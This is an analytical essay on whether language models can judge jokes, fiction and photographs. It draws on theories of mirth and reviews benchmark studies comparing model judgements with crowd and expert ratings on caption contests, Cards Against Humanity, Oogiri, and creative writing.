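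The editor is a weaker example than she appears, because she may feel slight amusement without showing it. Tiredness also seems to impair judgement more than it would if only reasons mattered. Hietalahti observes that a person can rank ten jokes by taste, but that the evaluation suffers after more than a hundred in a short time. He offers no data, and ordinary fatigue might explain the decline. Another explanation is that the editor normally relies on her amusement and judges less well once it has worn off.

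The editor also learned to judge jokes by being amused thousands of times and noticing what amused her. Like the cook who judges a soup from its recipe, she draws on past experience. A model has learned from other people's reports of being amused. Hietalahti raises the possibility of having a program that never tires do the ranking, but a program that has never enjoyed jokes may have no fresh response to preserve. The editor's example shows that a judge need not be amused each time, but it leaves open whether someone who had never been amused could judge jokes.

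### Mirth as a reward for catching mistakes

One approach is to ask what amusement does for people. Hurley, Dennett and Adams, in *Inside Jokes* (2011), argue that mirth, the pleasure of amusement, evolved as a reward for finding mistaken assumptions. People have to think quickly with incomplete information, so they constantly assume things they haven't checked. Some of the resulting errors are obvious. *Hee Hee=MC2*, the Washington Examiner's review of the book, describes someone who plans to use a colleague's office, thinking he is away, and finds him at his desk. Other errors are hidden and take effort to find, so natural selection "had to bribe the brain with pleasure" to look for them, as Amir (2025) writes in *In Memoriam*, a tribute to Dennett.

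Greengross and Mankoff list the theory's five conditions. An assumption must be active in a person's current picture of a situation, must have entered it unnoticed, and must be taken as true. The person must then discover that the assumption is false, and the discovery must not cause any strong negative emotion. A listener to the Frisbee pun assumes, without noticing, that an explanation is about to occur to the man, then realises that the Frisbee was getting bigger because it was getting closer. Nobody has been seriously hurt, so the discovery is a pleasure. Comedians deliberately create such errors for people who have come to enjoy that pleasure for its own sake.

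Greengross and Mankoff raise two good objections. First, many people laugh at an episode of *Seinfeld* that they have seen several times, though they should have no false assumption left to correct. Second, nobody has given a rule that would let independent judges agree on which hidden assumption a joke contains. The book contrasts two stories about a woman who forgets to stop at a cash machine. In one, a friend's question reminds her. In the other, she realises only when she searches for the receipt to check her balance. Hurley and his co-authors count only the second as funny, because her search depended on a false belief. The reviewers can't see why the first story doesn't involve one too, and they doubt that the second is funny at all.

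Since the theory defines mirth by its function, it doesn't rule out a machine that has it, and the book's last chapter discusses whether people could make a robot with a sense of humour. For a language model to have a counterpart of mirth, it would first have to settle on the wrong reading of the Frisbee sentence. This could happen, because the model processes the words in order and "I wondered why" makes the idiom likely, but a model that gave weight to both readings throughout would have no mistake to catch. The model would then have to register that an assumption had failed, not just that a word was improbable, since a misprint is improbable too. Catching the mistake would also have to be rewarding, in the sense of making the model more inclined to look for others.

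Training involves something a little like this. Pretraining corrects a model's wrong predictions, but it treats misprints and puns alike, and it is normally over before a user types in a joke. Training on mathematics problems with checkable answers comes closer, because a model that catches its own false assumptions partway through will get more answers right. The reward, however, is usually for the right answer rather than for catching the false assumption.

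To look for mirth in a finished model, researchers could search for an internal state that arises when an unnoticed assumption turns out to be wrong, both in puns and in ordinary reasoning. The state should weaken when the mistake has grave consequences, and it should affect what the model does next. Dennett thought that kind of influence was very important. In an interview that Amir quotes, he called emotion "the control system of cognition", because a person's emotional state determines what they think about next.

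If a model's "this is funny" came from such a state, the verdict would have a better claim to be first-hand than one based on other people's reactions. But a theory of what mirth does cannot show that the model feels anything, and feeling was the most demanding of the four standards for a genuine judgement.

### Five preconditions for a sense of humour

Hietalahti holds that a machine with a humanlike sense of humour would need much more than an error detector: a worldview, self-consciousness, self-reflection, self-criticism and the capacity to lose control. He adds that even these might not be enough. He was writing in 2021, largely about joke generators and social robots. His conditions are for a sense of humour, which is a lasting trait, and judging a single pun soundly might require less.

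Of the things he says humour requires, Hietalahti argues most fully for a worldview. Jokes depend on expectations that people pick up from their society, and people learn throughout life what is funny, to whom and when. Someone who didn't know that Frisbees fly at people's heads would miss the Frisbee pun. But he uses "worldview" in different senses. In his final list it means understanding contexts, which a chatbot may do to a considerable degree. Earlier he links it to a unique personality and a way of dealing with the problems of existence, which understanding the pun hardly requires.

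He mostly assumes that humour requires self-consciousness, calling it a "sensible assumption" that people have a sense of humour because they are self-conscious and know only part of what surrounds them. An all-knowing being could hardly be surprised by a joke, which is a reason to require limited knowledge. It isn't a reason to require self-consciousness, because a system can have limited knowledge without being aware of itself.

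Hietalahti's argument for self-reflection and self-criticism is that humour reaches its highest form when people laugh at themselves, because they then recognise their limits and try to become better. This shows at most that the best humour needs both abilities, since he also says that a sense of humour in its simplest form is a capability to understand humorous occurrences. *Inside Jokes*, by Dennett and his co-authors, offers some independent support by treating laughing at oneself as primary and laughing at others as secondary. But its theory requires only that people catch their own mistakes, not that they try to become morally better.

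The requirement to lose control comes from the philosopher Helmuth Plessner, who described laughter as a breakdown of the balance between a person and his body. This fits helpless laughter, but people are often amused without laughing. Hietalahti's list replaces losing control with being "able to go against its programming", and he gives little argument for treating the two as equivalent. A person who can't stop laughing is overtaken by a bodily reflex and isn't rebelling against anything. A chatbot that ignores its developer's instructions has arguably gone against its programming, but nobody would take that as a sign of amusement.

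## Tests of models against human judgements of jokes

Researchers have no accepted test of whether a model is amused by a joke, but they can test whether it picks the jokes that people find funny. They have done so with cartoon captions, a party game and a Japanese comedy format. The answer key for each test is a record of what particular people chose.

### The New Yorker caption contest

Each week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in more than 6,000 suggestions. For several years, visitors to a voting page rated the captions "funny", "somewhat funny" or "unfunny", and software combined their votes into a ranking. The archive of cartoons, captions and rankings has become a standard test of whether models understand humour.

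In 2023 a team led by Jack Hessel turned the cartoon caption contest into three tasks. In the matching task, a model sees a cartoon and five captions and has to find the one written for that cartoon. In the ranking task, it sees two captions for the same cartoon and has to pick the one people preferred. In the explanation task, it has to say why a caption is funny.

A model can do the matching task without any sense of which jokes are good. Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, give the example of a cartoon showing a giant amoeba in an aeroplane seat. The right caption is "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats." One of the wrong ones is about a medical bill. A model that connects "single-celled" with amoebas and "seats" with aeroplanes will choose correctly. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 83% on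 300 such questions, while 21 graduate students, who answered 15 each, averaged 53%. OpenAI has a partnership with the magazine's publisher, so o3 may also have had more exposure to this style of humour, though Vural and colleagues note that the partnership doesn't show it trained on the captions.

A model may also be able to explain a joke without being able to judge how funny it is. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) had o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, explain captions, and a humour expert found that more than 85% of the explanations captured the joke. But their prompt introduced the caption as the winning one, and they apparently used it for weak captions as well as strong ones, so the explanations don't show that the model could tell which captions were funnier. When the researchers gave o1-preview's explanations to GPT-4o,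 GPT-4o's accuracy at ranking captions rose only from 73% to 76%. GPT-4o's own explanations lowered it to 71%.

The ranking task comes closest to testing comic judgement. Zhou and colleagues report that the best models in earlier work, including versions of GPT-4, picked the crowd's favourite in about 67% of pairs.

Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) included a harder version of the caption contest in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, a benchmark of 23 tasks meant to test general reasoning. They made each task harder until two of Google's models scored below 70% on it, so a low score partly reflects how they built the test. They also wanted a program to be able to mark every answer. That suits the benchmark's arithmetic and logic puzzles, but for jokes it assumes that one caption really is funnier than another.

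### Teaching a model the crowd's taste

Zhou and colleagues tested models on two kinds of caption pair from 100 cartoons. The easier pairs matched a caption from the crowd's top ten with one ranked 1,000 to 1,009, and the harder pairs matched one ranked 30 to 39 with one ranked 300 to 309. With 6,000 entries a week, even the lower-ranked caption in a harder pair finished in about the top 5%, so both were probably decent jokes.

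The models received a written description of each cartoon instead of the picture. GPT-4o had produced the descriptions for an earlier study, and the researchers found errors in 89 of the 379. For example, GPT-4o had described two snakes, one of them swallowing an animal, as a turtle and a snake facing each other. Correcting the descriptions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70% to 73%, so some apparent failures of taste result from misidentifying what is in the picture.

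Asking a model to imitate someone from the contest's audience helped little. The researchers tried nine personas, including a literature student, a lawyer in her fifties and Robert Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor. On a sample of 200 easier pairs, the lawyer persona did best, raising GPT-4o's score from 73.5% to 76.5%, while the Mankoff persona made no difference. The lawyer persona's gain may have been luck, since it amounts to six pairs. On the full test, GPT-4o with the best persona, worked examples and o1-preview's explanations scored only 67.3%.

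Training on the crowd's own choices worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 caption pairs from 279 other cartoons to pick the caption that the crowd had ranked higher. Its accuracy rose to 82.4% on the easier pairs, and from 53.9% to 63.2% on the harder ones.

Five experts, including well-known cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts, also chose between captions for 50 of the cartoons. They averaged 78% on the easier pairs and 61.6% on the harder ones, slightly below the tuned model. Mankoff, who created the contest and is one of the paper's authors, did best, with 85.3% and 68%. According to a note beside the results, the tuned model outperforms the best expert, but the figures show Mankoff ahead. His lead is uncertain because on the easier pairs it was 2.9 points, the same as the paper's margin of error for his score alone.

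The comparison is uneven in other ways. The experts saw the actual cartoons, while the model had corrected descriptions and explanations of both captions. The experts' easier pairs always contained the crowd's first choice, whereas the model's could contain any of the top ten. Most importantly, the model had trained on thousands of this crowd's judgements, while the researchers had asked the experts to choose the funnier caption rather than guess how the crowd had voted.

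### When the expert and the crowd disagree

Vural and colleagues, including Mankoff, trained open models from the Qwen family to reason about captions. They trained the models first on podcasts and books about caption writing, then on worked examples of reasoning, and finally with rewards that depended mainly on picking the right caption. The largest model improved from 55.6% to 76.1% on the original ranking task, compared with 62.9% for o3. But it scored 50.9% on pairs like the harder ones in Zhou and colleagues' study, no better than guessing.

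Another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the worked examples. Its prompt could include the crowd's choice and an instruction to support that choice "with strong reasoning". The Qwen models therefore learned to explain why one caption is funnier partly from arguments written to fit a verdict the crowd had already given, which readers of their explanations should bear in mind.

The researchers also tested a caption expert from their own team. The expert was right every time on the original matching and ranking tasks, but agreed with the crowd on only 60% of the easier pairs and 40% of the harder ones.

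| Judge | Study | Top 10 against 1,000–1,009 | 30–39 against 300–309 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mankoff | Zhou and colleagues | 85.3% | 68.0% |
| Five experts, average | Zhou and colleagues | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4o, tuned on the crowd's choices | Zhou and colleagues | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted only | Zhou and colleagues | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| One expert | Vural and colleagues | 60.0% | 40.0% |
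| 21 graduate students, average | Vural and colleagues | 54.7% | 52.3% |
| o3 | Vural and colleagues | 69.1% | 54.6% |
| Largest tuned Qwen model | Vural and colleagues | 62.6% | 50.9% |

The expert's 40% score, which is below chance, probably reflects a difference in taste rather than an inability to tell which caption was funnier. Vural and colleagues suggest that experts value originality and craft, while the crowd favours jokes that more people can enjoy.

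The reliability of the expert's 40% score depends on how many pairs the expert judged, which the paper leaves unclear. The students answered 15 questions per task. If the expert did the same, the score means six right answers, and someone guessing at random would get six or fewer about 30% of the time. If the expert judged all 350 harder pairs, as the models did, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

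The five experts in the earlier study provide better evidence that experts have a taste of their own. On average, two experts agreed with each other on 67.7% of the harder pairs, while each expert agreed with the crowd on 61.6%. If the experts' departures from the crowd had been unrelated, two experts would have agreed on only about 53% of pairs (0.616² + 0.384²), so they must often have departed from the crowd on the same pairs. They may share standards that the crowd lacks, or the ranking may have misplaced some captions because too few people had voted on them.

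On the harder pairs, the students matched the crowd 52.3% of the time, so any one student's choices barely reflected the crowd's preference. The students were volunteers from the researchers' own group and may not share the tastes of the magazine's voters. A small majority among many voters can also put one caption far above another, even if each voter's choice is close to random.

It is therefore hard to say what the correct answer is. If the crowd's ranking is correct, the expert made mistakes and the tuned GPT-4o judges captions better than most professionals. If the experts are correct, training on the crowd's votes teaches a model the wrong taste, and a higher score means the model has learned it more thoroughly. There may also be no single answer for two decent captions, in which case each ranking records what one audience enjoys.

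Hume would have trusted the practised critics, but his standard was their joint verdict, and experts who disagree on a third of the harder pairs don't reach one. If the crowd's judgements are the answer key instead, a comedy editor who cuts a line she knows would get a laugh will be marked wrong, even though such cuts are part of her job.

The tasks also don't clearly separate judging jokes from predicting how people judge them. In one prompt, Vural and colleagues asked the model to pick the joke "rated as funnier by people", which is a request to predict a vote.

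### Cards Against Humanity and the look of a shared taste

In the party game Cards Against Humanity, players complete the sentence on a black card with a phrase from a white card, often with crude or offensive results. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) took 4,947 rounds from an online version in which a single player picks the funniest of ten white cards. Between January and March 2026, they gave the same choices to Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They gave each model every round twice, with the white cards in a different random order each time.

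The models picked the player's card in 13 to 18% of rounds, where guessing would score 10%. Claude did best, and GPT and DeepSeek did worst. A much simpler method beat them all, matching the player 19% of the time. It ignored the black card and always chose the white card with the highest win rate in other rounds.

The models' low scores don't prove that they are poor judges. Each round records only one player's choice, so the data can't be used to measure how often a second player would have picked the same card. If two players would agree only about 19% of the time, the models match players' choices not much less often than another player would. The researchers also checked whether the models closely matched any particular group of players, since the averages could have hidden this. They found no sign of such a match among the 824 players they could identify, though the sample was too small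 to detect subtle differences.

The models agreed with one another more than they agreed with people. Pairs of models chose the same card in 21 to 45% of rounds. This could reflect a shared sense of humour that differs from ours, but a shared bias could produce the same pattern. Suppose that three of the ten white cards mention bodily functions, and that two programs ignore the black card and each pick one of those three at random. They will choose the same card a third of the time. A player whose choices have nothing to do with bodily functions will match either program only 10% of the time.

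The models favoured certain topics. In four of the five, 31 to 40% of the chosen cards involved bodily humour, compared with 21% of the cards that people chose. Sexual themes made up 29 to 38% of those four models' choices and 24% of people's. GPT, the fifth model, chose sexual cards much less often than people did. All five models picked cards about politics and identity less often than people did, which Fettach and colleagues think may be an effect of safety training.

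To measure how strong such leanings were, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each system's choices, using only the topics of the white cards and their positions in the list, not the black card. The model correctly predicted about 35% of the choices made by Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini, 24% of Claude's and 17% of GPT's.

A card's position in the list influenced all five systems' choices. DeepSeek favoured the third card and Grok the last. This is a defect in a judge, because position has nothing to do with how funny a card is. But it can't explain why the models agreed. Fettach and colleagues compared one model's choices from the first shuffle with another's from the second, so two programs that always picked the third card would have agreed only about 10% of the time. The models' shared preference for certain topics is a likelier cause.

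A leaning towards crude jokes may itself be a kind of taste. A man who loves lavatory humour has a sense of humour, even if his friends can predict what he will laugh at. But he also responds to how well a particular joke works. The models may do so too, since topic and position didn't explain most of their choices. GPT's choices were the hardest to predict from topic and position, yet it was among the worst at matching human judgements.

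### Good jokes in the wrong place

In Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game, players receive a topic and reply with a punchline. In one topic from *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025), players have to tear up a coupon and say one line. The most popular reply was "A funeral director shouldn't say things like, 'See you next time!'" People found GPT-4.1's reply, "So, this makes it zero calories now, right?", much less funny.

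The researchers gathered eight replies to each of 200 topics. Three came from Oogiri websites, where users' votes had ranked one best, one in the middle and one worst. A fourth was a popular reply to an unrelated topic, and a fifth was deliberately serious. The remaining three were jokes by GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Four native Japanese speakers rated each reply from 0 to 4 for overall funniness and for five other qualities. The three models then rated the same replies on the same scales. Asking for a score makes this test more like an ordinary conversation with a chatbot than the other two tests are, because a user who wants an opinion on a joke usually supplies only one joke.

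The models' funniness scores correlated only weakly with people's. The rank correlation was 0.27 for Claude, 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.17 for Gemini. Among only the most popular replies, the correlation was close to zero for all three.

| Type of reply | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Least popular | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
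| Popular reply to another topic | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
| Serious | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

People found the misplaced replies the least funny, below even the serious ones. Gemini scored them almost as high as the best replies, and the other two models also gave them more than 2 out of 4. GPT-4.1 gave them 2.6 for relevance, while people gave them 0.9.

A misplaced reply was a good joke in its original setting and still has the form of a punchline, which the models seem to have rewarded. They could tell jokes from serious replies but were poor at judging whether a joke was funny. On average, GPT-4.1 gave feeble Oogiri replies nearly the same score as excellent ones.

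Sakabe and colleagues suspect that training models to be cooperative and positive has made them lenient. That would help to explain why their scores for jokes fell in a narrow range, although the models did give low scores to serious replies. GPT-4.1 and Claude also scored the jokes written by all three models above the most popular human replies, while people placed those jokes below middling human replies.

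The other ratings suggest that the models were responding to novelty, which was the quality most closely associated with funniness for all three. For people it was empathy, defined as how easily someone can picture the situation and relate to the feelings in it. This fits the high scores for misplaced replies, which GPT-4.1 and Gemini rated the most novel. In terms of incongruity theory, a reply that has nothing to do with its topic is incongruous, but the listener has no way to resolve the incongruity.

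Still, these are correlations between scores that the same raters gave to the same replies. A person who has just laughed at a reply may call it relatable for that reason. The correlations show which qualities went together for people and for models, but they can't prove that either group based its verdicts on them. The models were current in spring 2025, and the result may not hold for later ones or for jokes in other languages.

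### Predicting laughs and judging jokes

Some of these results count against a model's comic judgement whichever view of taste is right. An expert and a crowd can reasonably differ over two decent captions, but hardly anyone thinks a punchline works just as well when moved to an unrelated topic. Misplaced replies therefore test a judge without requiring people to agree on which good joke is best. Comparing a model with the record of each white card is similarly useful, because a score that a judge could achieve without reading the black card is no evidence that it understood the joke.

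Strong agreement with people is harder to interpret than weak agreement, because a model like the tuned GPT-4o may only have learned to predict what one magazine's voters will choose. Pairs of captions on which experts agree with each other but not with the crowd would be more informative. A model with comic judgement should be able to predict which caption the crowd will prefer and also identify which is better, and the two answers should sometimes differ. Researchers can also alter the word a pun depends on and see whether the model's judgement changes.

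## Tests of models against human judgements of writing and pictures

A test of taste in writing has to remove faults that have little to do with taste, because a judge can often pick the better of two essays by noticing mistakes in the other. Reward models are good at this, and reach about 95% on RewardBench, a standard test that emphasises safety, factual errors and following instructions. The problem is greater for essays and stories, which often have such faults, than for jokes, few of which fail because of a factual error.

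### Pairs with no mistakes to find

*Beyond Correctness* tried to do this with WritingPreferenceBench, its benchmark of 1,800 pairs of texts. Two creative-writing instructors sketched tasks in 51 categories, from poems and fantasy stories to eulogies and meeting minutes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the sketches into full prompts. Twenty models then wrote five answers to each prompt. An automatic filter threw out about 15% of the answers because they contained serious grammatical errors, contradicted the facts or ignored the prompt. Annotators with eight hours' training scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant original and fit to publish.

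If both texts in a pair are grammatical, on-topic elegies of similar length, a judge has to respond to originality, style or emotional force, because it can't find the better one by counting errors. Those qualities are closer to what people want to know about when they ask whether their poem is good.

The filtering left some differences other than taste between the paired texts. The preferred English texts varied three times as much in length as the rejected ones. Closely matched pairs would have given both groups about the same spread, so many pairs must have differed a good deal in length. The rejected Chinese texts had a median score of 1, a grade that covers rigid templates and awkward wording, which some people would call faults rather than matters of taste. Every text was also written by a machine, so the benchmark tests whether a model can tell a good machine-written poem from a duller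 one, and the results might not apply to good poems written by people.

Fourteen LLM judges, all models from 2025 or earlier, agreed with the annotators on 53.9% of pairs on average. Seven reward models averaged 58.2%. Individual judges differed from chance, although *Beyond Correctness* treats their average as no better than chance. On the English pairs, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.7%, both above 50% by far more than the margin of error. OpenAI's o3 scored 42% on the 600 Chinese pairs, too far below 50% to be chance, so it apparently had a consistent preference that ran against the annotators'. If some judges share the annotators' taste and others have the opposite taste, their average will be near 50% even though neither group is choosing at random.

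The abstract also reports 81.8% for "generative" reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing, but that is one model's score on the English pairs. Another generative model of the same size scored only 56.8% in English, and the three models of this type average about 65% across both languages. Reasoning can't fully explain the generative models' higher scores, because LLM judges with reasoning modes did no better than those without. The four reward models that output only a score averaged 52.7%, but this figure is also doubtful. One of the four, AceMath, was developed for mathematics, and its English results are almost identical to another model's in every genre, which looks like a copying error.

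The judges' results varied widely between genres. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the annotators on 80% of the English poetry pairs and 35% of the English scripts, while o3 matched them on 72% and 22%. The researchers conclude that models rely on brittle rules of thumb for each genre. But the samples are tiny, since the poetry percentages come in steps of four points, which implies about 25 pairs, and the script percentages imply about 23. The abstract's lowest figure, 18.2% for a reward model on Chinese poetry, appears to be two right answers out of eleven.

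Thirteen of the fourteen judges scored below 50% on the English scripts, and none did on the English poems. The models may judge scripts by a common standard that the four English annotators did not share. A few unusual pairs of scripts could also produce this pattern, since all the judges saw the same scripts.

The results include no human judge for comparison, so even Doubao-1.5-Pro's 68.7% agreement could be close to human performance or far below it.

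### Full marks for machine-written stories

When one of the texts is by a person, another problem is self-preference, an LLM judge's tendency to score machine-written text above human text that people rate equally. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, took 100 short stories from a Reddit writing forum and had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 100 more. They asked 115 people to rate stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, without saying who or what had written each story. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B then rated the same stories on the same scales.

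People saw little difference between the two groups of stories. They gave the machine stories significantly higher scores for authenticity and elaboration, but the differences on the other nine qualities could have been due to chance. Llama scored the machine stories higher on all eleven. On six of them, including originality and overall creativity, it gave every machine story full marks.

| Quality | People, human stories | People, machine stories | Llama, human stories | Llama, machine stories |
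|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |

Llama gave high scores to nearly all the stories, and scored those written by machines higher. On overall creativity, the machine stories led by 0.10 points, almost exactly the lead that people gave them, and the difference is statistically significant only because Llama's scores hardly vary. The gap might have been larger if stories could score above 5. The self-preference is clearer on novelty, where Llama's gap was 0.70 points and people's was 0.15. Nearly every story got 5 out of 5 for creativity from Llama, so a writer would learn almost nothing from that score. Experiments that alter the text could test whether Llama would also score nonsense highly.

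Llama had written none of the stories, so it wasn't favouring its own work. It may favour a style that many models share.

Tutone and colleagues also checked whether Llama could at least rank the human stories as people did. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, with an adjustment for ties. The highest correlation was 0.31, for elaboration. It was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, so Llama's ratings of surprise were almost unrelated to people's. Even a perceptive judge would have struggled to match the human rankings, because each story had only about 2.2 human ratings, and an average of so few is unreliable.

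Another comparison is harder to excuse. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th of a story's N tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. A story in which every token had a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. Llama tended to give higher scores for novelty and originality to stories whose wording it could predict more easily. People also gave slightly higher marks to more predictable stories, and some unpredictable wording in amateur fiction is just clumsy. Even so, a judge of originality should be able to recognise predictable wording.

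The human ratings also have a weakness. About 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers and could read the stories in Italian, but Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written stories. Anyone who read those translations was comparing machine prose with machine prose, which may partly explain why people found the two groups so similar. The only model judge was Llama 3.3, an older open model that may be more biased than current ones.

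### Kafka, pulp magazines and the effect of fame

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SAGE*, had more encouraging results. They asked GPT-5-mini to score 100 short stories on twelve qualities, grouped under cultural representation, emotional depth and philosophical depth. Fifty were canonical stories by writers such as Kafka, Joyce and Chekhov, thirty came from commercial magazines from 1880 to 1950, such as *Weird Tales*, and open language models wrote the other twenty. GPT-5-mini reviewed each assessment in five rounds, checking for its own biases and for evidence to support its scores.

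The canonical stories averaged 4.02 out of 5, the pulp stories 3.85 and the machine-written stories 2.83. Most critics would probably accept that order. The machine-written stories came closest to the canonical ones on emotional depth and were much further behind on cultural representation and philosophical depth.

GPT-5-mini could have reached this result by recognising the stories. Its training data almost certainly included a great deal about Kafka, and *The Metamorphosis* is easy to identify from its opening, in which Gregor Samsa wakes up as an insect. Wang and Zhou told the model to rely only on the text, but that instruction doesn't remove what it learned about Kafka in training.

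Wang and Zhou also ran the whole test a second time without the text, giving the model only each story's title and author and asking it to report what critics thought. The mean scores barely changed, differing by at most 0.05 points across the three groups of qualities. Wang and Zhou suspect two causes. Reading and reputation may lead to the same assessment because both reflect real quality, and familiar prose may also bring back criticism the model has memorized.

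The matching averages are weaker evidence than they look, because they would also have matched if half the stories had gone up by a point and half had gone down by a point. The scores need to be compared story by story. The second condition also oddly included the machine-written stories, which had no critical reception for GPT-5-mini to report, yet it returned scores for every one. If it gave low scores to titles it didn't recognise, those scores reflected the stories' obscurity rather than poor quality.

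Fame alone doesn't explain the scores. Pulp stories came within 0.17 points of the canon, and a judge relying only on literary reputation would surely have marked them lower. They fell short most in philosophical depth and least in emotional depth, which is believable for magazine fiction. But the pulp authors included H. P. Lovecraft and Edgar Rice Burroughs, who are well known. A fairer test would use new stories by accomplished writers that no critic has yet discussed.

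GPT-5-mini's low scores for machine stories are compatible with Llama's high ones because the two experiments used different stories. In *SAGE*, the machine stories came from a 2024 collection, and Wang and Zhou deliberately included ten with average or low ratings. The human stories came from anthologies. The other experiment compared much newer models with Reddit users. The same judge could prefer Joyce to an old open model and GPT-5.2 to an amateur without being inconsistent.

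Wang and Zhou report more than 94% agreement between raters, but both raters were GPT-5-mini. They also give conflicting accounts of whether the second rater could see the first one's work. They acknowledge that no literary critic scored the stories, so the result shows that the model's scores are repeatable but not whether a critic would agree with them.

### Which critique helps the photographer

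*Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* uses models both to critique pictures and to judge the critiques. In the main test, the four LLM judges preferred the frontier models' critiques to the human ones in 52 to 99% of pairs, depending on the model and the judge. The judges agreed on whether the model or the human critiques won for every model except the two smallest.

The frontier models succeeded partly because their critiques were longer. The human critiques averaged 54 words, while the models, which had a limit of 150 words, averaged between 101 and 151. When the researchers asked for 30 to 60 words instead, each judge's overall preference for the machine critiques fell by 6 to 19 points. The share of pairs in which Claude Opus 5 preferred Gemma 4's critiques to the human ones fell from 67% to 46%. The two strongest models, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5, still beat the human critics with all four judges.

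The models were also much less selective than people. Human critics mentioned composition in 48% of their critiques and mood in about 11%, while the models mentioned composition in at least 97% and mood in 61 to 83%. The researchers counted these mentions with keyword lists, which miss some of the informal ways people make the same points, so the real gaps are smaller. Whether selectivity helps depends on what the photographer needs. Someone whose horizon is crooked may be better off hearing only that, but a judge who rewards coverage will prefer a critique that also discusses the light, colours and mood.

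Some of what the models wrote didn't depend on the picture. The researchers gave the models a photographer's title and description but no photograph, and measured how closely the resulting critiques resembled the human ones. Scores were usually around 0.6, and removing the photograph lowered them by only 0.03 on average. It lowered the scores of Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5 more, by 0.09 and 0.07, so the best models seem to make more use of the photograph. Kimi-K2.6 also correctly refused to critique 11% of the missing photographs.

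When asked how similar two critiques were in substance, the four judges gave closely matching answers, and two human annotators broadly agreed with them. The judges disagreed only about which critique was more useful. Human critics also often agree on how to describe a work but disagree about its merit.

However, the human annotators in the study rated only similarity, and no person chose the more useful critique. The frontier models won only in comparisons judged by other models, and Llama's behaviour with short stories is a reason to treat those judgements with caution. A survey of the photographers who had asked for help could settle which critiques were more useful.

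### Whose taste is the yardstick

Most of these tests assume that people's pooled judgements make a suitable answer key, but those judgements depend heavily on which people the researchers ask. Experts and the crowd disagree about cartoon captions, and they seem to disagree about fiction too. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) tried to explain why some studies find that readers prefer machine writing while others find that readers strongly dislike it. They reanalysed five public datasets with 1,471 texts and 101 readers. For four of the datasets, they report how often readers preferred the machine's text.

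| Readers | Human writers | Machine writers | Machine text preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Average writers | A small fine-tuned model | 57.6% |
| 10 literature students | Writing students | 12 language models | 23.0% |
| 6 literary experts | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | *New Yorker* authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

Marco and colleagues reduced each text to 17 numbers, such as average sentence length, vocabulary diversity and variation in emotional tone. For each reader, they took pairs of texts that the reader had rated differently and subtracted one text's numbers from the other's. They then trained a small statistical model to use these differences to predict which text the reader had preferred. The numbers the model relied on gave them a rough profile of that reader's priorities.

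The sorting program, which had no information about who was an expert, divided the profiles into two groups. One group, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. The other, mostly critics and professional writers, gave more weight to the range of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and how feeling changes through the story. The literature students were split between the two groups.

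If this is right, a judge that agrees with one group will often disagree with the other, and neither result shows that the judge has bad taste. The son with the garden poem may want to know how his relatives will react to it or whether a poetry editor would print it. A model that has learned from ordinary raters can probably predict the relatives' reaction better than the editor's decision.

The evidence for two kinds of reader is less solid than the grouping suggests, because the experts and the lay readers never read the same texts. The business students compared film synopses by average writers with those of a small model, while the critics compared *New Yorker* stories with texts by chatbots from 2023 or earlier. The business students might also have preferred the *New Yorker* stories if they had read them. The profiles have the same problem, because the statistical model relies on whatever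 separates good texts from bad ones in a particular dataset. If the *New Yorker* stories differed from the chatbots' texts chiefly in emotional tone, emotional tone would appear to matter to anyone who preferred the stories. The expert profile also rests on only 13 critics and writers. Marco and colleagues say that their results are associations and that experiments would be needed to establish causes.

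No one has yet given both groups the same stories, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 57.6% to 2.2% is due to better-trained readers and how much to better human writers.

### Preferences that nobody can put into words

A preference for one poem over another can have verifiable, articulable and tacit parts. The verifiable part depends on things anyone can check, such as whether a sonnet has fourteen lines. The articulable part depends on reasons a reader can state and others can dispute, such as that the middle stanza is slack. The tacit part is what remains when the reader still prefers the first poem but can't say why, or when every reason she gives applies equally well to the second.

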